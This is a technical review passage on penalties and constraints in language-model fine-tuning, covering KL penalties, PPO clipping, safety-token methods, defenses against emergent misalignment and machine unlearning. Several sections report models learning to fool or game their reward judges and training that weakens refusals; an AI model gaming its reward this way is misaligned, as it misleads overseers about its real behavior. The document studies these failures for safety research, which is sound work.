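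The table gives the coefficients for λ = 4. A positive coefficient means that training lowers the risk, and a negative one means that training raises it.

| Penalty | g = 0.5: anchor | g = 0.5: open-ended | g = −0.3: anchor | g = −0.3: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| AIR | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| AIR with a squared hinge | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At g = 0.5, AIR no longer makes the anchor worse. But at g = −0.3, where the model scores better on the open-ended prompt, AIR raises that prompt's risk. The penalty can change only the open-ended risk, but it still acts on both signs of the gap. Wang and colleagues intend this, because an open-ended score above the anchor's may mean that the model has learned to fool the judge. But if the higher score reflects better behavior, AIR penalizes a real improvement. The last row is a one-sided alternative,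 λ max(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ], 0)², which they did not test.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics tasks. The base method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often the model handled every version of a task correctly. The new tasks came from different models and procedures than the training tasks.

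| Method | Safety, familiar tasks | Moral, familiar | Math, familiar | Safety, new tasks | Moral, new | Math, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% | 34.31% | 64.60% | 13.73% | 14.71% | 40.71% |
| With V-REx | 35.40% | 7.15% | 60.71% | 8.82% | 3.68% | 42.48% |
| With AIR | 84.62% | 59.85% | 63.72% | 60.78% | 47.79% | 61.06% |

AIR improved the average by 12.71 percentage points on familiar tasks and 33.49 points on new ones. V-REx did much less damage in mathematics than in safety or moral reasoning. Wang and colleagues say this is because a program can check most mathematics answers, so the two kinds of prompt differ little in reliability. With a different base method, GSPO, AIR lowered the score on new mathematics tasks from 54.87% to 51.33%.

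V-REx failed in the direction the derivation predicts, but the derivation may not account for the size of the failure. AIR's weight in these experiments was 0.0008. If V-REx had a similar weight, λg could exceed 1 only with a gap above 1,250, but rewards on the open-ended safety prompts ranged from −2 to 3.75. Much of the damage would then need another explanation, such as noise in the estimated gap.

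Wang and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad judge, which gave full reward to any open-ended response containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". Plain GRPO and AIR both produced models that earned nearly the maximum reward from this judge. The GRPO model had not become safe by a stricter judge's standard, but the AIR model did well on it. The anchors evidently helped, but because the AIR model's inflated score stayed high, this test doesn't show that AIR's downward push made the model safer.

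## KL penalties: holding a model near its starting point

A cost limit or a reward target acts on a score that a developer has chosen. A KL penalty compares everything the model might write with what a reference model would write, so it can resist changes that nobody thought to measure. But it contains no information about which outputs are bad. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the standard form to train GPT-2. Each response y to a prompt x earns

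r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where r is the score from a reward model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β KL(π‖π_ref). It kept the text coherent and kept the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable.

### What it costs to change one behavior

Suppose again that a model shows a bad behavior in 10% of its responses, and training changes the rate to m. If nothing else changes, the divergence of the new policy from the old one is

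m log(m / 0.10) + (1 − m) log((1 − m) / 0.90)

This formula gives the penalties quoted earlier: −0.0322 + 0.0835, or about 0.051, for a fall to 2%, and 0.1058 − 0.0763, or about 0.029, for a rise to 18%. The safer move incurs 1.7 times the penalty, as much as a rise to about 21% would. The gradients differ even more, with the penalty pushing the rate back toward 10% about 2.5 times as hard at 2% as at 18%. KL depends on ratios, and a fall to 2% divides the rate by five while a rise to 18% less than doubles it. For a behavior that starts at 90%, a rise incurs a larger penalty than an equal fall, and for one that starts at 50%, the two penalties are the same.

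The reward decides which way the model moves. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) restates a standard result, that the best policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the bad responses all earn Δ more reward than the others, their odds are multiplied by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a reward that favors the bad behavior by 0.068 raises its probability from 10% to 18%. Lowering the probability from 10% to 2% requires a reward that disfavors the behavior by 0.169. The paper's heading for this result is "KL regularization creates a finite target, not a correct one". *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that near the optimum, lowering the probability of bad outputs further means giving up some of the total return, which includes the penalty.

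The two orders of KL differ most when a behavior disappears or takes over completely:

| Change in the rate | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 18% | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| 10% to 2% | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| 10% to 0% | 0.105 | Infinite |
| 10% to 100% | 2.303 | Infinite |

Only the reverse order, KL(new‖old), lets training eliminate a bad behavior, but it also restricts new responses more. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the new model can't give any probability to a response that had none under the old model. This blocks new good responses as well as new harmful ones.

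The last row also shows that a loose KL limit guarantees little. The divergence over whole responses is at least as large as the divergence in the rate of any one behavior, so a limit of 0.029 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) would keep a behavior that starts at 10% between about 3.6% and 18%. At 2.3 nats, the same behavior can already occur in every response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in some runs, over continuations of 24 tokens.

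Even a tight limit covers only the prompts on which the developer measures it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) train models with a safety instruction in the prompt and test them without it. A KL penalty applied during such training would measure the model's behavior only with the instruction present.

A harmful change may also incur only a small penalty because it is short. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The usual per-token penalty is zero only where a token's probability is unchanged, and the total grows with the number of tokens that change. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving its long reasoning alone and changing only the final answer. Switching from refusal to compliance in the first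 few words of a response would incur little penalty for the same reason.

### Fixed weights, budgets and controllers

With a fixed weight β, the penalty pulls toward the reference from the first step. A KL budget, such as the squared hinge in *DisCO*, does nothing until the divergence passes a limit. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a controller that adjusts β during training, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. With a target T, the controller computes

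e = clip((KL − T) / T, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The table compares the three at a limit or target of 8 nats. The numbers multiply the gradient of the divergence.

| Method | At a KL of 4 | At a KL of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Budget, squared hinge of weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Controller, weight now 0.1 | 0.1, falling 2% per update | 0.1, rising 2% per update |

The controller corrects errors on both sides of its target, but it never rewards the model for moving away from the reference. Because it multiplies β by a positive number, β can't reach zero or turn negative. When the divergence is too low, the controller only weakens the pull toward the reference and leaves the reward to move the policy away. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore describe the target as, in effect, an upper limit, with β changing as a Lagrange multiplier would. β changes slowly, taking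 about 35 updates to halve or double.

Some evidence suggests that penalizing a policy while it is still within the allowed distance adds little. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) tested a penalty on how far updates move the policy and found that applying it only outside a trust region worked about as well as applying it everywhere. This is close to a direct comparison of one-sided and two-sided constraints, but only for constraints on distance, not on behavior.

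### Where PPO's clipping is one-sided

PPO limits movement differently, by ignoring some of the reward's push. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the objective takes these values:

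| Advantage | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7, pushes ρ up | 1, pushes ρ up | 1.2, no push |
| −1 | −0.8, no push | −1, pushes ρ down | −1.3, pushes ρ down |

When a token did better than average, PPO raises its probability only until ρ reaches 1.2. If ρ has fallen to 0.7, PPO still raises it, because doing so corrects a mistake. When a token did worse than average, PPO lowers its probability only until ρ reaches 0.8, and it still applies the full downward push if ρ is 1.3. Clipping is therefore one-sided for each sign of the advantage. It limits movement in the rewarded direction and never blocks a correction.

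That direction isn't necessarily the safe one. If the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a high score, clipping limits the answer's growth but leaves the push toward it in place whenever its probability has fallen. Clipping also doesn't pull a token's probability back once it passes the limit. The token's own push is then zero, so updates from other tokens can carry it further. The comparison also restarts with each batch, so the probability of a token that stops at the limit every time can still grow by 20% per batch, or about sixfold in ten batches.

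Clipping matters for stability. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that two runs trained with neither the ratio ρ nor clipping collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps. A sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilized the method.

### Unequal clip limits

*DAPO* (2025) has no KL term in its objective and sets separate clipping limits, 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, usually with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28. The higher upper limit mainly helps rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% before clipping applies, instead of 1.2%. A token at 90% is unaffected because it would reach 100% before either upper limit.

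Raising the upper clipping limit, ε_high, is meant to preserve entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with little entropy keeps producing the same answers and stops finding better ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it. Raising ε_high reduces clipping at the upper limit and so increases entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that raising ε_high helped its models retain entropy during long training.

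Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that a larger ε_low, such as 0.28, should worsen the loss of entropy, while a smaller one keeps training from suppressing unlikely tokens too far. The effect of loosening or tightening the clipping therefore depends on which limit changes.

A fixed upper limit may also let entropy rise too far. The adaptive version in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the limit, ε_high, by comparing entropy with its initial value. If entropy is lower, the method multiplies ε_high by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32. If entropy is higher, it multiplies ε_high by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2. The method therefore controls entropy in both directions, even though ε_high is a one-sided limit.

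A higher ε_high lets an unwanted behavior become common in fewer batches, and entropy measurements don't reveal this. Suppose a flawed reward favors a token with a probability of 0.1%, and each batch multiplies that probability by the maximum factor, 1 + ε_high. The probability reaches 10% after 26 batches with an ε_high of 0.2, and after 19 with 0.28.

### Making the penalty selective

A developer can limit the KL penalty to the tokens that matter for safety. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful prompts and identified the tokens whose probabilities differed most. These included "I", "cannot" and "but". Boosting 50 such tokens in the base model cut the success rate of attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens did not help. Their method, PACT, applies the KL penalty to the safety tokens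 and leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely unconstrained.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and added the parts of PACT one at a time. The last two columns show how often harmful requests succeeded on two benchmarks.

| Constraint | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.90% | 83.71% | 95.00% |
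| KL on the full vocabulary | 89.30% | 36.74% | 73.00% |
| KL on safety tokens only | 88.50% | 25.88% | 69.00% |
| More weight on the most important ones | 89.20% | 18.85% | 51.50% |
| Reference partly shielded from the prompt | 88.70% | 6.71% | 10.50% |
| Less shielding later in the answer | 89.10% | 5.75% | 13.50% |

Narrowing the penalty helped, but correcting the reference helped much more. When the reference model is given a harmful request followed by a compliant answer, it too becomes less likely to refuse, so matching its predictions does little to preserve refusal. To correct this, PACT mixes in the reference's predictions from the answer without the request.

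PACT's weights also move the target. Suppose the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability and one has three times the weight of the other. The target is then 75% and 25%, so the penalty pushes the model beyond its starting point from the first step. This may help explain why PACT made the model slightly safer than the original when the data contained nothing harmful, with StrongREJECT falling from 1.60% to 0.96%. The penalty remains two-sided around its new target. The tests measured task accuracy and responses to harmful requests but not how often the model refused harmless ones, so they can't show whether PACT causes overcorrection.

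Other methods choose which tokens to penalize in order to improve task performance. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the KL penalty where the model is uncertain and slightly outperforms the ordinary penalty over a wide range of settings. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the penalty on tokens essential to the reasoning. Once a response exceeds its length limit, the method drops the penalty on redundant tokens and adds a term that lowers their probability. This part of the method is one-sided because it acts only on excess length.

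To make KL one-sided about a behavior, the developer has to separate the rate of that behavior from everything else. If a classifier sorts responses into bad and other, the divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(rate) + m KL(bad) + (1 − m) KL(other)

The first part is the two-outcome divergence worked out above for a behavior that starts at 10%. The other two compare the policies within each group of responses. A one-sided version would keep KL(rate) when m is above its starting value and set it to zero otherwise, so a fall to 2% would add no penalty through this part. The third part could still protect fluency and other abilities.

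*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar separation for skills. Its penalty, CoKL, preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers but lets their total probability rise. In experiments where a model learned new tasks after old ones, CoKL struck a favorable balance between keeping old abilities and learning new ones. Yang and colleagues' one-way method also treats changes differently depending on their direction, but it favors the direction the reward favors, so it helps safety only if the reward promotes safety.

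### KL against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty during fine-tuning on the kind of narrow, harmful data that makes models broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields, and computed the penalty on those examples with a weight of 0.1. A good defense would prevent misaligned answers to general questions while still letting the model learn the narrow task, even though that task is harmful here.

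| Training data | General misalignment, no defense | With KL | Narrow misalignment, no defense | With KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but also a third to three-fifths of the narrow learning. Changing the penalty's weight only traded general misalignment against narrow learning. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 left the narrow learning intact but allowed 10.25% general misalignment. A weight of 0.3 eliminated the general misalignment but cut the narrow rate to 6.60%.

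On harmless tasks, the KL penalty prevented learning in one case and improved it in another. In the first, the model had to simplify arithmetic after the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions. With KL, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, which the model also could not answer at first, KL raised the score from 41.60% to 44.55%. The original model may have given the correct arithmetic answers much less probability than the correct Faroese ones, which would make them harder to learn under the penalty. Moving all the probability to a token that has 10% under the reference model gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, compared with 9.2 for a token that has 0.01%.

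A smaller model trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics scored 90.7% without a KL penalty and 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, averaged over three seeds. With a weight of 1.0 it scored 61.3%, below the 66.3% it scored before training. The other figures come from single runs.

These tests provide little evidence about whether a KL penalty obstructs improvements in safety, because the original model gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of the general questions and had almost no room to improve. A one-sided constraint on that rate would have had nearly the same effect. The KL penalty's harm was to performance on the tasks. Being two-sided is also not enough for a constraint to protect the model. A penalty on the squared distance between the old and new activations barely changed the misalignment at any weight tested.

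Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models assigned the answers low probability. With this method, general misalignment on the medical data was 1.48% and narrow misalignment was 52.35%. But 10.62% of the general answers were incoherent, compared with 0.54% under the KL penalty. Preventative steering, which adds a harmful trait's direction to the activations during training, also reduced misalignment but disrupted the reinforcement learning.

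In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues avoided some of the drawbacks of a KL penalty by applying it to different data. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice but computed KL only on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, so the penalty didn't directly oppose the new medical answers. Of the seven methods they compared, KL and a preference loss gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. Adding the 300 examples to the training data helped only when they gave those examples more weight, and the model then learned the task less well.

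The difference between KL penalties and added examples may come from how far each pushes the model. Ordinary training on an example keeps rewarding a higher probability for that exact answer, so the model can memorize 300 answers without staying aligned on anything else. A KL penalty is lowest when the model's predictions match the reference model's, so it doesn't reward raising an answer's probability past that point.

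In their second experiment, Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with wrong answers. The examples available for the constraint showed an assistant correcting people about capital cities. The KL penalty again did well, but removing the part of each task gradient that lay along the gradient from those examples gave the best balance. The uncertainty was wide even with six seeds. Only examples about common divisors prevented the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic.

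### Dropping or reshaping KL

Whether a developer can safely drop the KL penalty depends on what else keeps training stable and what the model needs to retain. *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to score how relevant documents are to a query. Without a KL penalty, the model's performance on two tests of general factual questions fell almost to zero. Applying the penalty to selected parts of the output kept the model's abilities close to their original level.

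Even a small, temporary KL penalty can help. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a 4B-class Gemma model to write database queries, with a KL weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Accuracy was about 2% better than in a run without KL. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 without KL, and the model continued to improve past step 100, while the run without KL stalled.

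Weak KL penalties didn't prevent collapse in two harder settings. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* trained with a single update per batch, so the importance ratio ρ was always 1 and clipping never acted. With a KL weight of 0.001, the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the penalty limits the average deviation but not the few updates to which the policy is most sensitive. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) used the same weight to train on responses from much older versions of the policy. Training collapsed, and the best accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

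A strong penalty can keep training stable but leave the policy too little freedom to improve, as a weight of 1.0 did during long training in *ARMOR* (2026). With weaker reverse KL, the policy abandoned useful lines of reasoning and its performance declined. Changing what the penalty measures can work better than changing its weight. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) computed KL on the queries instead of the model's responses and improved results by an average of 15.9%. Training without either kind of KL penalty failed to converge.

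A KL penalty does not protect against a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge it could learn to fool, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger judge assessed the results, all five models showed similar reward hacking. They had learned to score well with the first judge without giving better answers.

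## Unlearning and preference training: how far to push a probability down

A KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, but some training has to move it away. Unlearning removes the effect of particular training examples, usually because they are private, copyrighted or dangerous. These examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. A typical method lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set while a second term, such as a KL penalty on retained examples, protects the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without those examples would produce such a model, but it is usually too expensive.

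This ideal is two-sided. In the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a model learns 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. A model that had never read about her might still guess that, say, 10% of the time. An unlearned model has forgotten too little if it gives that answer 50% of the time, and too much if it gives it 0.1% of the time.

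Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a lower bound on the second error. In this example, the KL divergence of the retrained model from the unlearned one is at least 0.37, the two-outcome divergence between 10% and 0.1%.

Researchers also use the term over-forgetting for damage outside the forget set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses it for forgetting that spreads to related facts the model should keep. A method can cause either kind of over-forgetting without the other.

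### Detecting errors on both sides

Forgetting too much can defeat the purpose of a deletion request. A membership inference attack uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. An unusually low loss suggests that it was. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that after unlearning, an excessively high loss also leaks this information. If a model's losses on biographies it never saw are between 2 and 3, and its loss on one biography is 9, an attacker can infer that someone had that biography removed.

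TOFU's main test, forget quality, catches both errors. For each forgotten question q, it computes a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer | q) / P(correct answer | q)

The average covers five wrong answers, the correct answer is a paraphrase of the original, and each probability is adjusted for length. R is low if the model retains the answer and high if training has suppressed it too far. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's by finding the largest gap, in either direction, between their cumulative distributions. Suppose 60% of the retrained model's ratios are below 1. An unlearned model with 90% below 1 retains too much, one with 30% below 1 has suppressed the answers too far, and the gap at that point is 0.3 in both cases. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference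 between the two models' ratios.

The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with 40 questions (two authors) and 0.0007 with 200 (ten authors). A broken model can also pass the test. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the only existing method to pass one version of the test, with a p-value of 0.58, had collapsed into poor text. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer the test uses. Researchers usually report forget quality together with model utility, which combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world.

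### Gradient ascent and a push that fades

The oldest approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimizing

log π(y|x)

for each forgotten answer y to a prompt x. This is an unbounded push. For a single token with probability p, its strength on the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is 1 − p. The push is therefore 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the token and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 1%, so it is strongest after the model has forgotten.

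Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When a model was trained to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Utility also dropped, and the model's answers became gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right step varied between cases with no clear pattern. A retain term doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Maini and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, and after two passes through the data, one model's answer about an author's career ended in "running running running".

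When *Confess What You Know* (2026) included text in the forget set that the model had never memorized, that text caused most of the damage to retained ability. This may be because such text starts with a low probability and so, under the formula, gets a push of nearly full strength from the first step.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, makes the push fade. Let r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

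(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how fast the push fades. The derivative of r^β is βr^β times the gradient of log π(y|x), so the gradient of the whole loss is

[2r^β / (1 + r^β)] ∇log π(y|x)

The part after the brackets is the gradient for gradient ascent. The part in brackets is a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

| Probability ratio r | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
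|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

With β = 0.1, the value used in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the weight has hardly changed when the answer is a hundred times less likely. But r is computed over the whole answer, so for an answer of 50 tokens it reaches 10⁻¹⁰ when the average token loses only 37% of its probability. The push therefore fades sooner on long answers than on short ones. SimNPO, a later variant introduced in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the reference model and adjusts for length. The paper argues that the comparison with the reference model spreads effort unevenly over easy and hard examples.

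NPO has no stopping point either, but it drifts much more slowly. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO preserves other abilities better than gradient ascent but forgets less.

### Losses that stop at a threshold

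A hinge can end the push altogether. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token until it reaches a set level. Their penalty for a token is

max(τ log V − H, 0)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, log V is the highest possible entropy, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once H reaches the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero.

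They compared this loss with others by training a 7-billion-parameter model to forget the Harry Potter books, changing only the forget loss. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the retrained model is the target.

| Forget loss | Knowledge of forgotten text | Verbatim recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, with a threshold | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 |
| Entropy, pushed to the maximum | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 |
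| Gradient ascent | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| NPO | 0.457 | 0.997 | 0.662 |
| Logit margin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| None (retrained model) | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.687 |

The top two rows differ only in τ, so comparing them directly tests the effect of stopping early. The threshold led to more forgetting and also preserved more of the knowledge meant to be retained. But each row except the last is a single run, and the remaining settings came from the version with the threshold, which may have disadvantaged the alternatives. NPO in particular barely changed verbatim recall.

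The threshold also let the model's knowledge of the forgotten text fall too far, to 0.110, compared with 0.303 for the retrained model. The threshold is based on vocabulary size, which has no connection to what a retrained model would know. The benchmark's combined score doesn't reveal this overshoot because it always rewards less knowledge of the forgotten text. The version with the threshold scores 0.823, while the retrained model scores 0.739.

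Toufikuzzaman and colleagues protect retained ability with a one-sided limit on the retain loss. The limit's multiplier rises quickly when the loss exceeds the limit and falls slowly when it doesn't, so the protection persists for some time after each violation. Without the limit, retained knowledge fell to 0.092.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) puts the threshold on a token's margin, which compares its logit with those of its most likely replacements. The hinge loss has no gradient once the replacements are ahead by a chosen amount, and training ends when enough of the tokens to be forgotten have passed the threshold. This also limits exact recall. If at least 16 tokens (80%) in a 20-token answer each have a probability of at most 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015.

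The method, MASC, took 88 seconds to forget 20 TOFU authors, while the other methods took between 305 and 983. On the Harry Potter books, it came close to the retrained model, scoring 30.9 for knowledge of the forgotten text and 65.3 for retained knowledge, compared with 30.3 and 68.7. On a collection of BBC news articles, it scored 19.4 and 23.1, while the retrained model scored 32.6 and 55.3. A hinge on each token therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge. MASC may have lost more of it on the news articles because the forgotten and retained articles share so much vocabulary.

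### Training toward a chosen output

A developer can also specify what the model should do instead, such as answer "I don't know" to questions it is meant to forget. This gives training an endpoint, but that endpoint is ideal only if a model retrained without the forgotten data would give the same answer. The model can also overcorrect. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to commonsense questions, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem on questions the model should still answer.

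Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets a target for activations instead. It trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations near a random target, while activations on harmless text stay near their original values. The penalty is two-sided around each target, but training toward a random target is no more likely than training toward "I don't know" to match what the retrained model would compute.

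Cong and colleagues try to match the retrained model itself. They train one small assistant model on the forget set and similar retained examples, and another on those retained examples alone. When the main model answers a question, their method, EASE, subtracts a multiple of the first assistant's logits and adds a multiple of the second's. Adding the second assistant's logits restores answers that the retained data supports, so the correction can raise a probability as well as lower it.

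They compared EASE with earlier methods on Llama-2-7B, for forget sets of 1% and 10% of the authors:

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Utility, 1% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 0 | 0.58 | About 0 | 0.56 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.48 | About 0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
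| NPO | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| DPO with a substitute answer | 0.27 | 0.54 | About 0 | 0.00 |
| EASE | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Gradient ascent collapsed completely on the larger forget set, and so did direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a substitute such as "I don't know" to the forgotten answer, so an endpoint alone is not enough to prevent collapse. Another score in the same tests rises as the model recalls less of the forgotten material. A developer who used only that score would choose the collapsed gradient ascent model (0.90) over the retrained model (0.54).

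The ranking of the less extreme methods is unsettled. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with the 10% forget set, NPO's forget quality was 0.56 and SimNPO's was 0.26, the reverse of their order on Llama-2-7B. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked SimNPO best of eight methods, with reservations about the ranking procedure. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the answers to be forgotten still had an average probability of 0.84 after SimNPO, compared with 0.12 in the retrained model. Results are much more consistent for gradient ascent, which collapses on large forget sets.

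Cong and colleagues also measured membership leaks on the BBC articles, using a score that is zero for the retrained model, negative when a model has forgotten too little and positive when it has forgotten too much. The original model scored −98.7. NPO scored 108.9 and gradient ascent with a retain term scored 108.1, so both still leaked membership, but now by forgetting too much. SimNPO scored 72.9 and EASE 31.1. Gradient ascent alone came closest to zero, at 20.1, but it lost all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

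### Stopping short and going past

By a different measure, most methods unlearn too little. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the correct token and its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. They tested fourteen methods on three sizes of model. In 41 of the 42 cases, the margin was larger than in the retrained model, and in the remaining case the model had lost its general ability. This is compatible with the overshoot on the BBC articles, because a model can have too high a loss on a whole text and still favor the correct token at one uncertain point.

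Yin and colleagues attribute the early stop to a balance between the retain and forgetting terms of the loss. Forgotten and retained answers share many phrases, so the retain term keeps up the probability of forgotten tokens while a forgetting term like NPO's weakens. They derive this balance for losses whose forgetting term weakens, but have to assume it for several others, including gradient ascent with a retain term. The early stop matters in practice because fine-tuning on only 20 of the forgotten examples restored much of the model's memory of the others.

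Their remedy adds a smooth version of a hinge, measured from the retrained model's margin m_ref:

(1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

Here m is the current margin and κ sets how sharply the curve bends. The push is at half strength when m equals m_ref and fades only below it, so training carries the model past the reference. With 20 authors to forget, the smallest models ended with margins that averaged 30.8 below the retrained model's, a factor of about 10^13 in relative probability. They were much harder to retrain. After the attack, the average overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten ones was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without the remedy. However, the models lost some of the ability they were meant to keep, and privacy didn't reliably improve. A standard attack's raw success score fell for 13 of the 14 methods, but it moved closer to chance for only six, because many models had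 overshot.

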